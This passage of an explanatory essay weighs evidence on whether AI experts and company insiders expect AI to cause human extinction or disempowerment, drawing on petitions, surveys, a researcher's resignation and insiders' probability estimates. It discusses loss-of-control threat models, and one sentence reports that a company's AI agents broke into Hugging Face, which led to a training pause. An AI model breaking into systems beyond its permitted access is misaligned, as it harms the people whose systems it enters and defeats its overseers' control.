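| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

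These figures are rough. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, not from the companies, and Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for company names, which could also pick up mentions in the comments. The Google row is the least reliable because the letter lists people from all over Google, including its cloud business, but the staff figure of 10,219 is far too small to cover the whole company.

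The table shows that about 4% of staff signed the letter, but the other 96% did not necessarily reject it. Like other petitions, the letter did not record refusals, so the share of staff who agree with it could be anywhere from about 4% to nearly 100%. The AI Impacts survey also lacked the views of people who did not reply, but it recorded disagreement among those who did.

The share who signed was also far larger among the best-known people, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on them. But the list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so not every AI company employee who signed is an AI expert. About a quarter of the signatories at launch (267) were anonymous to the public, so outsiders can't judge their expertise.

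Rewording a statement can change how many people sign it, even if nobody's views change. Four of the five invented researchers from earlier could sign a sentence like the one from 2023, but only one could sign "AI will probably end or disempower humanity".

The four lists of names overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and co-wrote the 2026 paper. Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song signed "Pacing the Frontier" and also co-wrote the paper. People may also sign partly because they respect someone who has already signed. This makes the four documents weaker evidence of consensus than if four separate groups had reached the same view independently.

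### Distraction and self-interest

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That complaint is stronger against public statements, because they are meant to direct attention. A minister who spends a week on a treaty about superintelligence can't spend that week on biased hiring software.

The organisers of the 2023 statement partly anticipated this. Their preamble refers to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", though the sentence that people signed and newspapers quoted mentions only extinction. Some signatories of the July letter include present harms among their reasons. One Meta employee starts his list of risks with discrimination and privacy violations. An Anthropic employee cites harm to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, and wants binding regulation now. Another signatory from Meta thinks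 people have exaggerated what the most advanced models can do in cybersecurity, but worries that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals.

These comments show that a person can care about both kinds of harm, but not that politicians and journalists will find time for both. Still, some of the proposed measures would help with either. For example, Chan and colleagues want companies to report incidents involving their internal AI systems, which would be useful for incidents as different as a stolen password and a system that nobody can switch off.

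Critics also suspect that warnings serve the companies. Saying that a product might overpower humanity advertises how capable it is, and rules on the pace of development could protect the current leaders from new competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* partly agrees, and advises taking insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt" because big companies gain from hype about their products.

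Some facts about the July letter lend the critics some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic's staff supplied 47% of the signatures at launch. If every company slowed down together, the leading company could keep its lead. Willison also notes that Anthropic did not sign a separate letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and that it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic replies that it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

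Some signatories share the suspicion. One OpenAI employee describes his support as "conflicted" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. A signatory at Thinking Machines writes that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands, and wants to start early to design something better. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

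Executives could also ask for collective rules out of either self-interest or sincere worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player would be better off if everyone held back, but nobody wants to hold back alone. OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face that month, which is stronger evidence of sincere worry than a signature. The suspicion of self-interest applies less to the academics, although their listed affiliations can be incomplete. The September paper lists Song under the University of California, Berkeley, but she had signed the July letter as a vice-president at Meta.

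### The International AI Safety Report

Unlike a petition, a jointly written report can include a disagreement as one of its findings. The most ambitious example is the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition appeared in February 2026. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to support a shared review of the science. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report.

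A group of researchers drafts the text. Senior advisers, outside reviewers and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on it, but the researchers have the final say. They assess the evidence and do not recommend particular policies, so nobody has to support a ban or a slowdown to take part.

According to the 2026 edition, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at roughly its current pace, or accelerate rapidly if AI starts to speed up AI research. The edition also notes that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. It would be hard to include any of this in a petition, because few people would sign a demand for action that began by saying progress might soon stop.

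The contributors are also more varied than the signatories of a typical statement. Chan and colleagues' reference list credits more than 90 people, from Hinton and Stuart Russell to Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the AI Impacts survey's questions, and Sayash Kapoor, who was unimpressed by AI-written research papers.

Being named on that list, however, is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature, because an adviser who commented on a draft may still disagree with parts of the final version. Writers who have to satisfy so many reviewers may also prefer cautious wording, which could make a majority view as hard to see as a minority view is in a petition. The report is therefore better evidence of which outcomes informed people consider plausible than of how many expect each one.

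CSET's workshop report on automated AI research, published a month earlier, also recorded disagreement among participants, on a smaller scale. It warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but called for preparations to start now.

Six of the September paper's 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, also contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired that report, which includes the possibility that progress might level off by 2030, and he has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. These positions are compatible, because someone can think progress may stall and still want a ban in case it doesn't.

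## What company leaders and employees say

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His claim extends beyond the people who sign petitions. If he is right, the people closest to the technology already agree that the second reading of "last invention" is possible.

### What Coxon heard and what he concluded

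*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the resignation thread of Coxon, who spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately".

According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the researcher told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotes from people at Anthropic, and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". But a researcher who expects AI to go well could also call these years crunch time, if she thinks they will determine how it goes.

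Extending the claim from those colleagues to "the people building AI" is an inference. Coxon had worked at two companies, so he had no comparable view of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which limits the claim further. They may accept in the abstract that AI could kill everyone, but it is a stretch to say they earnestly believe it.

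At Anthropic, three safety researchers backed Coxon within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Their replies are good evidence that the fear is common among Anthropic's safety staff. But they are only three of the more than 5,500 staff the company had on LinkedIn that summer.

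The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended Silicon Valley parties and conferences and interviewed researchers off the record. Summarizing her findings, Qureshi writes that many AI researchers expect AI to displace jobs on a large scale and that "some" think it might kill everyone.

Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and that they could damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He did not claim to have seen a dangerous system that the public hasn't. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* adds that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe, and told people to look at what the chief executives had already said in public.

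The claim drew more than 100 million views, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people receptive to the claim by September, and that an "availability cascade" may have followed, in which people find a claim, true or false, more plausible simply because they keep hearing it.

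### The insiders' numbers

Coxon's sentence includes no probability, but Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade", or by September 2036, at more than 10%. VandeHei and Allen's article opens by saying the three researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", a much shorter period. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, though Hubinger probably doesn't think it is. In NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he adds that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

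Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a higher figure in October. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before he moved to an organisation called Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and says that what people do over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome. He gives no date for the deaths, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years. He also says he isn't claiming precision. He argues that several basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he doesn't expect them to be resolved until it is too late to change course.

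Hubinger and Irving may therefore disagree less than they appear to. The same person could consistently put the chance of extinction at 15% by 2036 and 50% over the whole future. Other well-known insiders' estimates also differ in both size and what they measure.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
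| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10% to 20% | A catastrophe driven by AI | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None given |

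Nanda's figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, where he calls it "ridiculously high". The figures for Amodei and Musk come from Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, and Hinton's comes from Lichtenberg. All six people chose to talk publicly about the danger, so their average would not show what a typical employee thinks.

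Other senior insiders expressed worry that same month without predicting extinction. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government*, 2026). Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI had just appointed to its nonprofit board, went further and saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). That is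 the second reading, since permanent loss of control counts as disempowerment, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

### Four leaders who build AI and warn about it

Sam Altman of OpenAI has written most about the first reading. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he said that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and that AI might let people do a decade of research in a year or even a month. He also expected people to keep finding new things to do and want, so he did not go as far as Good, who thought people would never need to invent again. On the second reading, he said the alignment problem had to be solved, but the essay's tone was cheerful. His tone had changed by September 2026. VandeHei and Allen report that he and other OpenAI leaders had just described AI as speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase, though those are the journalists' words.

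Amodei's position on the first reading is bolder. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that "powerful AI", a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, could be one or two years away, although it might take considerably longer. He thought people could still find purpose without being the best in the world at anything. He took seriously the danger of AI systems acting on their own goals, but he rejected the idea that disaster is inevitable and thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. This is consistent with his 25% estimate that things will go "really, really badly". That phrase could also include a dictatorship using AI to hold on to power, which he has warned about separately.

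Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declines to estimate the probability of human extinction or disempowerment. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a number would imply precision nobody has, but that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. He gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. His test for AGI is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1900 could come up with relativity. This is close to Good's idea, because a machine that passed would be inventing at the level of the best human scientists.

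Musk gives more credence to both readings than most. In addition to giving the 20% figure, he predicted in November 2025 that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. When he launched his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity and that, even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it.

All four agree that AI could end humanity and that it may soon do much of the inventing, but none says it will probably end humanity. Amodei called on 12 September 2026 for slower development, and Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving thought this was too little. He said that the companies overestimate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could simply stop on their own.

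### Leaders and researchers who reject the warning

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start his own company, has given two reasons for dismissing fears of extinction. First, he argues that large language models, which learn mostly from text, don't really understand the physical world and can't plan well, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. Second, he argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build systems whose objectives keep them under human control.

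LeCun's first reason is about timing, and it isn't reassuring if another method works, including the one his own company is pursuing. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, so he accepts much of the first reading. He and Hubinger disagree mainly about his second reason. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. LeCun thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people will solve as they build the systems, much as they made jet engines reliable. Nobody has tested either view on a superintelligent system, because none exists.

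Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objects mainly to the effects of the warnings. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He criticised what he took to be Amodei's view, that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and preferred development in the open. In January 2026 he complained that talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. These remarks are about who should build AI and how people should talk about it, with almost nothing on the probability of extinction. His calm doesn't come from thinking that AGI is distant, since PJ Media lists him among the industry figures who openly invoked its arrival in September 2026.

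Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs an AI start-up, asked policymakers in February 2025 to base policy on science instead of science fiction about utopia or apocalypse. She thinks far-fetched scenarios distract attention from what current systems do. But she also co-led a group advising California, whose report that year argued that lawmakers should consider risks that nobody has yet observed as well.

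Mark Zuckerberg plays down the danger without denying it. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta had seen the first glimpses of its systems improving themselves, but he gave the safety problems only a couple of sentences. He objected mainly to the first reading. He criticised others in the industry for wanting a central superintelligence to automate all valuable work while people live on its output, and said Meta would instead give everyone a personal system to pursue their own goals. On his account, people would keep creating things because they want to, which is compatible with Good's claim that they would no longer need to.

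Some ordinary employees also doubt that AI will cause mass deaths. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian report on a BBC article, describes doubters who have worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. A few answered the BBC's questions with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so few details and so little evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. His argument counters the view that doom is certain, but Hubinger's 10% estimate only requires that models might pursue such goals.

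The BBC's sceptics were few and as self-selected as the people who backed Coxon, but they are enough to refute the literal claim that all the people building AI fear it will kill everyone.

### Do insiders know something the public doesn't?

Insiders may be giving these warnings because they see unreleased systems. VandeHei and Allen, who say they had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, think this access makes it "reckless" to ignore their warnings. If this explanation is right, people with more access should be more worried than similar people with less, and their worry should rise when a new system appears.

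Marks's remark about senior staff fits the first prediction, and Clark's post fits the second. Hinton also fits the second, since he had thought human-level AI was decades away and changed his mind while at Google. But senior staff at Anthropic include its founders, who set the company up partly because they were already worried, so seniority may reflect what people already believed as much as what they have access to.

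Differences in access don't explain as easily what Coxon saw at his two employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both build frontier models, yet he found the danger well understood at only one of them. The BBC's sceptics had also worked inside leading companies. Coxon and Hubinger both say that present models can't cause extinction, so even someone who understood these models perfectly would have to guess about their successors. Access gives insiders an advantage in judging how fast AI is improving, but it helps them much less in judging whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence.

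### Did they believe it before they joined?

People may also join these companies because they already think AI will be world-changing and dangerous. If so, they should have been worried before they were hired, and worry should be greatest at the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

Christiano wrote a 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, several years before Anthropic existed, and Chivers describes it as influential. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its safety work, and moves like his contributed to the difference he later reported between the companies. According to Mesazhi's account of a BBC article, Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding a safety research company, told the BBC that AI company employees "didn't wake up last week" thinking that AI would kill everyone.

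People also choose to leave. Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, and Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed proper government oversight. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will seem calmer than the people the company originally hired. Selection can therefore make a company's staff either more or less worried. Clark, who began to wonder about the pace only in September 2026, doesn't fit this pattern. Selection also affects the sceptics, since a researcher who thinks superintelligence is an immediate threat is unlikely to join a company whose founder thinks it isn't.

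### Does fear sell AI?

Critics of the signed statements suspect that such warnings are advertisements. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The industry has spread the story but did not invent it. Vinge was making the argument in 1993, when no company had an AI model like today's to sell.

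If the warnings are motivated by money, they should come mainly from people who own shares, present the company as able to handle the danger, and fade when they start to threaten sales. The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. Coxon's post came days after OpenAI released a model that it promoted as a leap towards AGI, and both companies were planning to sell shares to the public.

Some employees' statements are hard to explain as marketing. Hubinger said publicly that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to reassure customers. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares.

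Coxon made a real sacrifice by resigning, but he still owns shares in OpenAI and hasn't disclosed how many. At a Stanford event after his resignation, a professor asked why he kept them, and Coxon replied "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The shares would gain value if his warning made AI look powerful, but they would probably lose value if governments adopted the temporary ban on improving AI models that he suggested in his thread. His fame may also help his career, since he has talked about moving into independent commentary or auditing. At the same event, he said he wasn't sure leaving was the right decision and that he might return to an AI company. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence than that of someone who gave up everything, though none of this makes him insincere.

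The commercial explanation also doesn't fit well with the companies whose leaders don't warn about AI. Nvidia and Meta would also gain from making AI look powerful, yet Huang and Zuckerberg play down the danger. Fear may sell for some kinds of company and confidence for others, but if the explanation covers both, it doesn't help much in predicting what a company's leaders will say.

### The cost of admitting danger

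Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Staff who call their product deadly might damage the company's reputation, invite lawsuits or lose their jobs. If these risks matter, we should expect people to say more in private and after they leave.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Coxon's report of private fears fits the explanation that employees don't dare to say what they think, but the report rests largely on his word. In the video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published after his resignation, Irving, one of the former employees, gave an estimate of 50%, while Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, said at least 10%. But people who are very worried are also more likely to leave, so the gap may have nothing to do with what employees dare to say. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps employees who want to raise concerns, has talked to more than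 100 governance researchers and surveyed company staff about the barriers they face, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

At least at some companies, the risks of speaking publicly don't deter all safety researchers, since Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Nanda all spoke while employed. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

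The law can also push in the opposite direction, because OpenAI and Anthropic must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, before they sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). The alarming language in Anthropic's filing is therefore a poor guide to what its executives believe.

### The wish to shape regulation

Leaders might give warnings to help their company get the rules it wants. If so, we would expect them to ask for rules that burden their rivals or take effect later, and to resist rules that would bind them now.

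TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Reuters saying that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, or want to help write it. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Altman, Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg had taken part in a meeting at which the US government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach. The same article says that Anthropic had refused to give the UK's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. A company that feared its own model would have had good reason to agree to the testing, though it might also have had practical or legal reasons to refuse.

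Two of the four people at that meeting warn about extinction and two play it down, so a preference for light regulation doesn't distinguish the two groups. The explanation is also weak for the employees. Coxon wants government intervention or a coordinated slowdown and would consider a ban on improving AI, and Irving wants to pause development now. Either measure would hurt the leading companies at least as much as their rivals. According to the Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Queally in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, Coxon also found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company's warnings are only a lobbying tactic.

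### Motives, sincerity and truth

A statement is weaker evidence of the speaker's beliefs when people who don't believe it also have a motive to say it. Suppose that 50 of 100 executives sincerely fear extinction and say so. If 40 of the others say the same because it helps their business, only 56% of the 90 warnings are sincere, and a listener who already thought that half of the executives were afraid learns almost nothing from hearing one. If only five of the others do so, 91% of the warnings are sincere, and each one is informative.

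Even in the first case, the motive doesn't make the warnings false. A roofer who says a roof is about to leak will earn money from the repair, but the roof may still be about to leak. The sensible response is to judge the arguments about feedback loops and alignment on their merits. The same applies to the sceptics. Huang sells chips and LeCun is building a competing kind of AI, but neither fact shows that they are wrong.

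Coxon's lost shares are evidence that he believes what he wrote, but they don't show that a superintelligence would kill people. Good sincerely believed his forecast too, and it was wrong. Sincere people who work together, read the same essays and hear each other's fears every day can also convince one another without new evidence.

### No representative survey of company staff

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what employees at the leading AI companies think about extinction or disempowerment. The nearest attempt is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI promises a report on the survey, which mainly covers how the companies manage risks and how staff raise concerns. Because employees choose whether to respond, people with concerns may well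 be over-represented, as in most of the evidence from company staff.

Palisade is more open than most about the limits of its interviews. SMARTmania reports that the organisers found people through their own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mainly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. By early autumn, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) features nine experts who issued warnings after Coxon's post but, like a petition, leaves out anyone who disagreed. The July petition reached about 4% of staff at three of the companies. Field interviewed seven current company researchers, chosen partly for their interest in the subject.

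A proper survey would not be difficult, because each company has a complete list of its employees. An outside organisation could draw a random sample from these lists, ask everyone in it for the probability of the same event by the same date, and report how many refused to answer. Anthropic already asks its technical staff how much Claude speeds up their work, and it could also ask whether they expect AI to cause human extinction.

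## Where the evidence agrees and why experts differ

Three groups of people and 241 language models have answered nearly the same question about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answers range from 5% to around 50%, so the figure a writer attributes to "the experts" depends heavily on whom the writer counts.

### One question, several answers

| Who answered | Date | Number | Median | Wording |
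|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | Caused by future AI advances, no deadline |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | Any cause, before 2100 |
| Audience of a Harvard book event | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% band | Caused by AI, if companies carry on largely unimpeded |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | 10% | Same as for the AI researchers |

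Some of the spread comes from the wording. The summit's organisers did not mention AI in their question, so attendees could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would raise their answers. The 2100 deadline would lower them. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, which rules out some ways of averting a disaster. The dates matter too, since the AI Impacts median rose to 10% in the 2024 survey.

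The bigger difference is who answered. The summit was for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and none of the 59 whose answers the organisers published gave less than 5%. At least half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less. This gap partly reflects who chooses to work on AI safety and whom the organisers of such a summit then invite.

The Harvard audience came to hear Nate Soares present the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 10 of the 89 rated their prior exposure to the subject as "expert level". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the median estimate of the risk rose to the 60–80% band after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. The mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, so the change in band exaggerates the shift.

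People within each group also disagreed. Half of the summit's answers fell between 14% and 50%. Among the AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. For the language models, the middle 90% ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%.

The models therefore came closest to a consensus, but their agreement is the least informative of the four because they may well have learned the published estimates during training. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Julian Kauk, who ran the study, warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that people don't have.

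People agree more when the question is about priorities. At the Harvard book event, the researchers turned the 2023 extinction statement into a survey question, which let people disagree in a way a petition doesn't. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. So even this weak claim can fail to win a majority, depending on who is asked.

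### When agreement is evidence

If experts did all agree, an outsider would still need a reason to think they were right. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, a common bias or a wish to present a united front. He gives three conditions:

1. Shared meaning. People have to use the key terms in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence. At a 1994 United Nations conference on population, delegates agreed on a document while keeping different ideas of what "reproductive rights" and "family planning" meant.
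2. Varied evidence. Several kinds of evidence should seem to support the conclusion. If a thousand people blindly follow a guru, their agreement is worth no more than the guru's opinion.
3. Diverse people. Suppose that many kinds of study all found passive smoking harmless, and then you learned that tobacco companies had paid for every one. You would stop trusting the consensus, even though the evidence looked varied.

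These conditions can be met to different degrees, and meeting them all makes knowledge likely but not certain. Miller doesn't require unanimity. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still a consensus that it does.

The 241 language models don't provide varied evidence, because they probably learned from much of the same text. Surveys of people have a different weakness. Miller describes the philosopher Steve Fuller's argument that agreement among survey respondents is a typical "accidental" consensus, because pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question in the same way, and rewording it can change the result.

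The table applies the three conditions to the evidence on both readings of "last invention".

| Evidence | First reading: machines take over inventing | Second reading: extinction or disempowerment | Shared meaning | Varied evidence | Diverse people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Median 60% that machines far surpass people within 30 years of HLMI | 51% gave at least 10% in 2024 | Weak: asking about jobs instead of tasks moves the date by 56 years | Mostly unknown, since respondents gave numbers and not reasons | Fairly good, but company researchers are probably under-represented |
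| Surveys cited for the opposite view | 51% call AGI inevitable, and 76% in another survey doubt that scaling will produce it | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry | Weak: the question on inevitability had no definition of AGI | Mostly unknown | Good: many fields and workplaces |
| Interviews | Most accept that AI can improve AI, but 16 of 25 voiced doubts about explosive growth | 20 of 25 see a severe risk, though not necessarily extinction | Better: the interviewer could ask people what they meant | Some: people gave different reasons | Weak: 25 people, many already interested in the subject |
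| Forecasting panels | Median 80% that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 | Median 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters | Good: detailed definitions and repeated rounds | Good for the next few years, poor for extinction | Mixed: several professions, but half of the tournament's experts dropped out |
| Signed statements and joint reports | Signatories want to prepare for automated AI research | Signatories call extinction a priority, without a probability | Weak for short statements, better for reports | Some in the reports, none in the short statements | Many countries and employers, but overlapping names |
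| Company leaders and employees | Leading executives say AI may soon do much of the inventing | Some call it possible, a few call it likely, and others dismiss it | Weak: people use phrases such as "really, really badly" | Some, but outsiders can't check much of it | Weak: a few companies, and many speakers have a financial stake |

No row does well on all three conditions. The forecasting panels come closest. Their better procedures made the disagreement about extinction clearer, but the two main groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight and stayed apart after months of debate.

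The two readings differ most in how varied their evidence is. People who think machines will take over inventing can point to test scores, company records and METR's outside estimate of the pace at Anthropic. These mainly show that AI is improving and helping with AI research, which is a long way from surpassing people at everything. People who think AI will end or disempower humanity have to rely much more on argument, because nobody has observed a superintelligent system.

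People with such different motives can still make the same mistake for separate reasons, as Miller's example of stomach ulcers shows. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. An influential paper seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

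A safety researcher's choice of career or an executive's wish to impress investors could lead them to take superintelligence more seriously than the evidence warrants. Other pressures, such as an academic's fear of looking like a crackpot, encourage scepticism. Nobody has measured which set of pressures is stronger.

Experts sometimes hide their disagreements on purpose. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that concealed major differences over how much was safe. According to Miller, they worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. The organisers of short statements on AI openly say that the signatories differ, but readers who see only the names and one sentence may get much the same impression of unity.

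### The comparison with climate science

Severin Field, who later led the interviews on automated AI research, compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He notes that climate scepticism has delayed action and warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. The comparison works as a warning about delay, but expert opinion on AI safety has a very different basis from expert opinion on climate.

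Climate scientists can measure temperatures and greenhouse gases and compare earlier predictions with what happened. Outsiders can also count what scientists have published. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes sorted the abstracts of papers matching the search term "global climate change" by position and found none that were sceptical. She also argued that the theory of human-caused climate change has the marks of good science, including successful predictions, agreement among different kinds of evidence, and survival of attempts to prove it false.

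Such a count is limited because someone has to judge what each paper supports. But it counts conclusions that researchers defended in print, so others can check them. A researcher who types "5%" into a survey box usually has no data or calculation behind the number for others to examine.

Counting papers on extinction from AI in the same way would be a poor measure of expert agreement. Researchers who think the idea is far-fetched rarely write papers about it, so most of the papers would come from people who take it seriously. The papers would also contain mainly arguments, models and experiments on today's systems, because extinction from AI can't yet be observed.

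The comparison is also a little unfair to AI researchers. Oreskes counted papers on whether people are changing the climate, which is already happening, not on whether climate change will wipe out humanity. The nearest equivalents in AI are claims about present systems, such as whether they can do a particular kind of programming, and experts can settle many of those by testing. A forecast that humanity will lose control of its future is harder to settle in any field.

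### Definitions, pace and control

Some experts seem to disagree only because they are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. Someone who uses that definition should give a higher probability than someone who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same future.

People can also read the same question in different ways, as three summit attendees did. One put the chance of human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future without humans as they are today as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. The third counted only a future in which people had lost control and few or none of their values survived.

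A yes-or-no question makes the problem worse, because an expert who puts the risk at 1% could honestly give either answer. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of five experts answered no to the title question.

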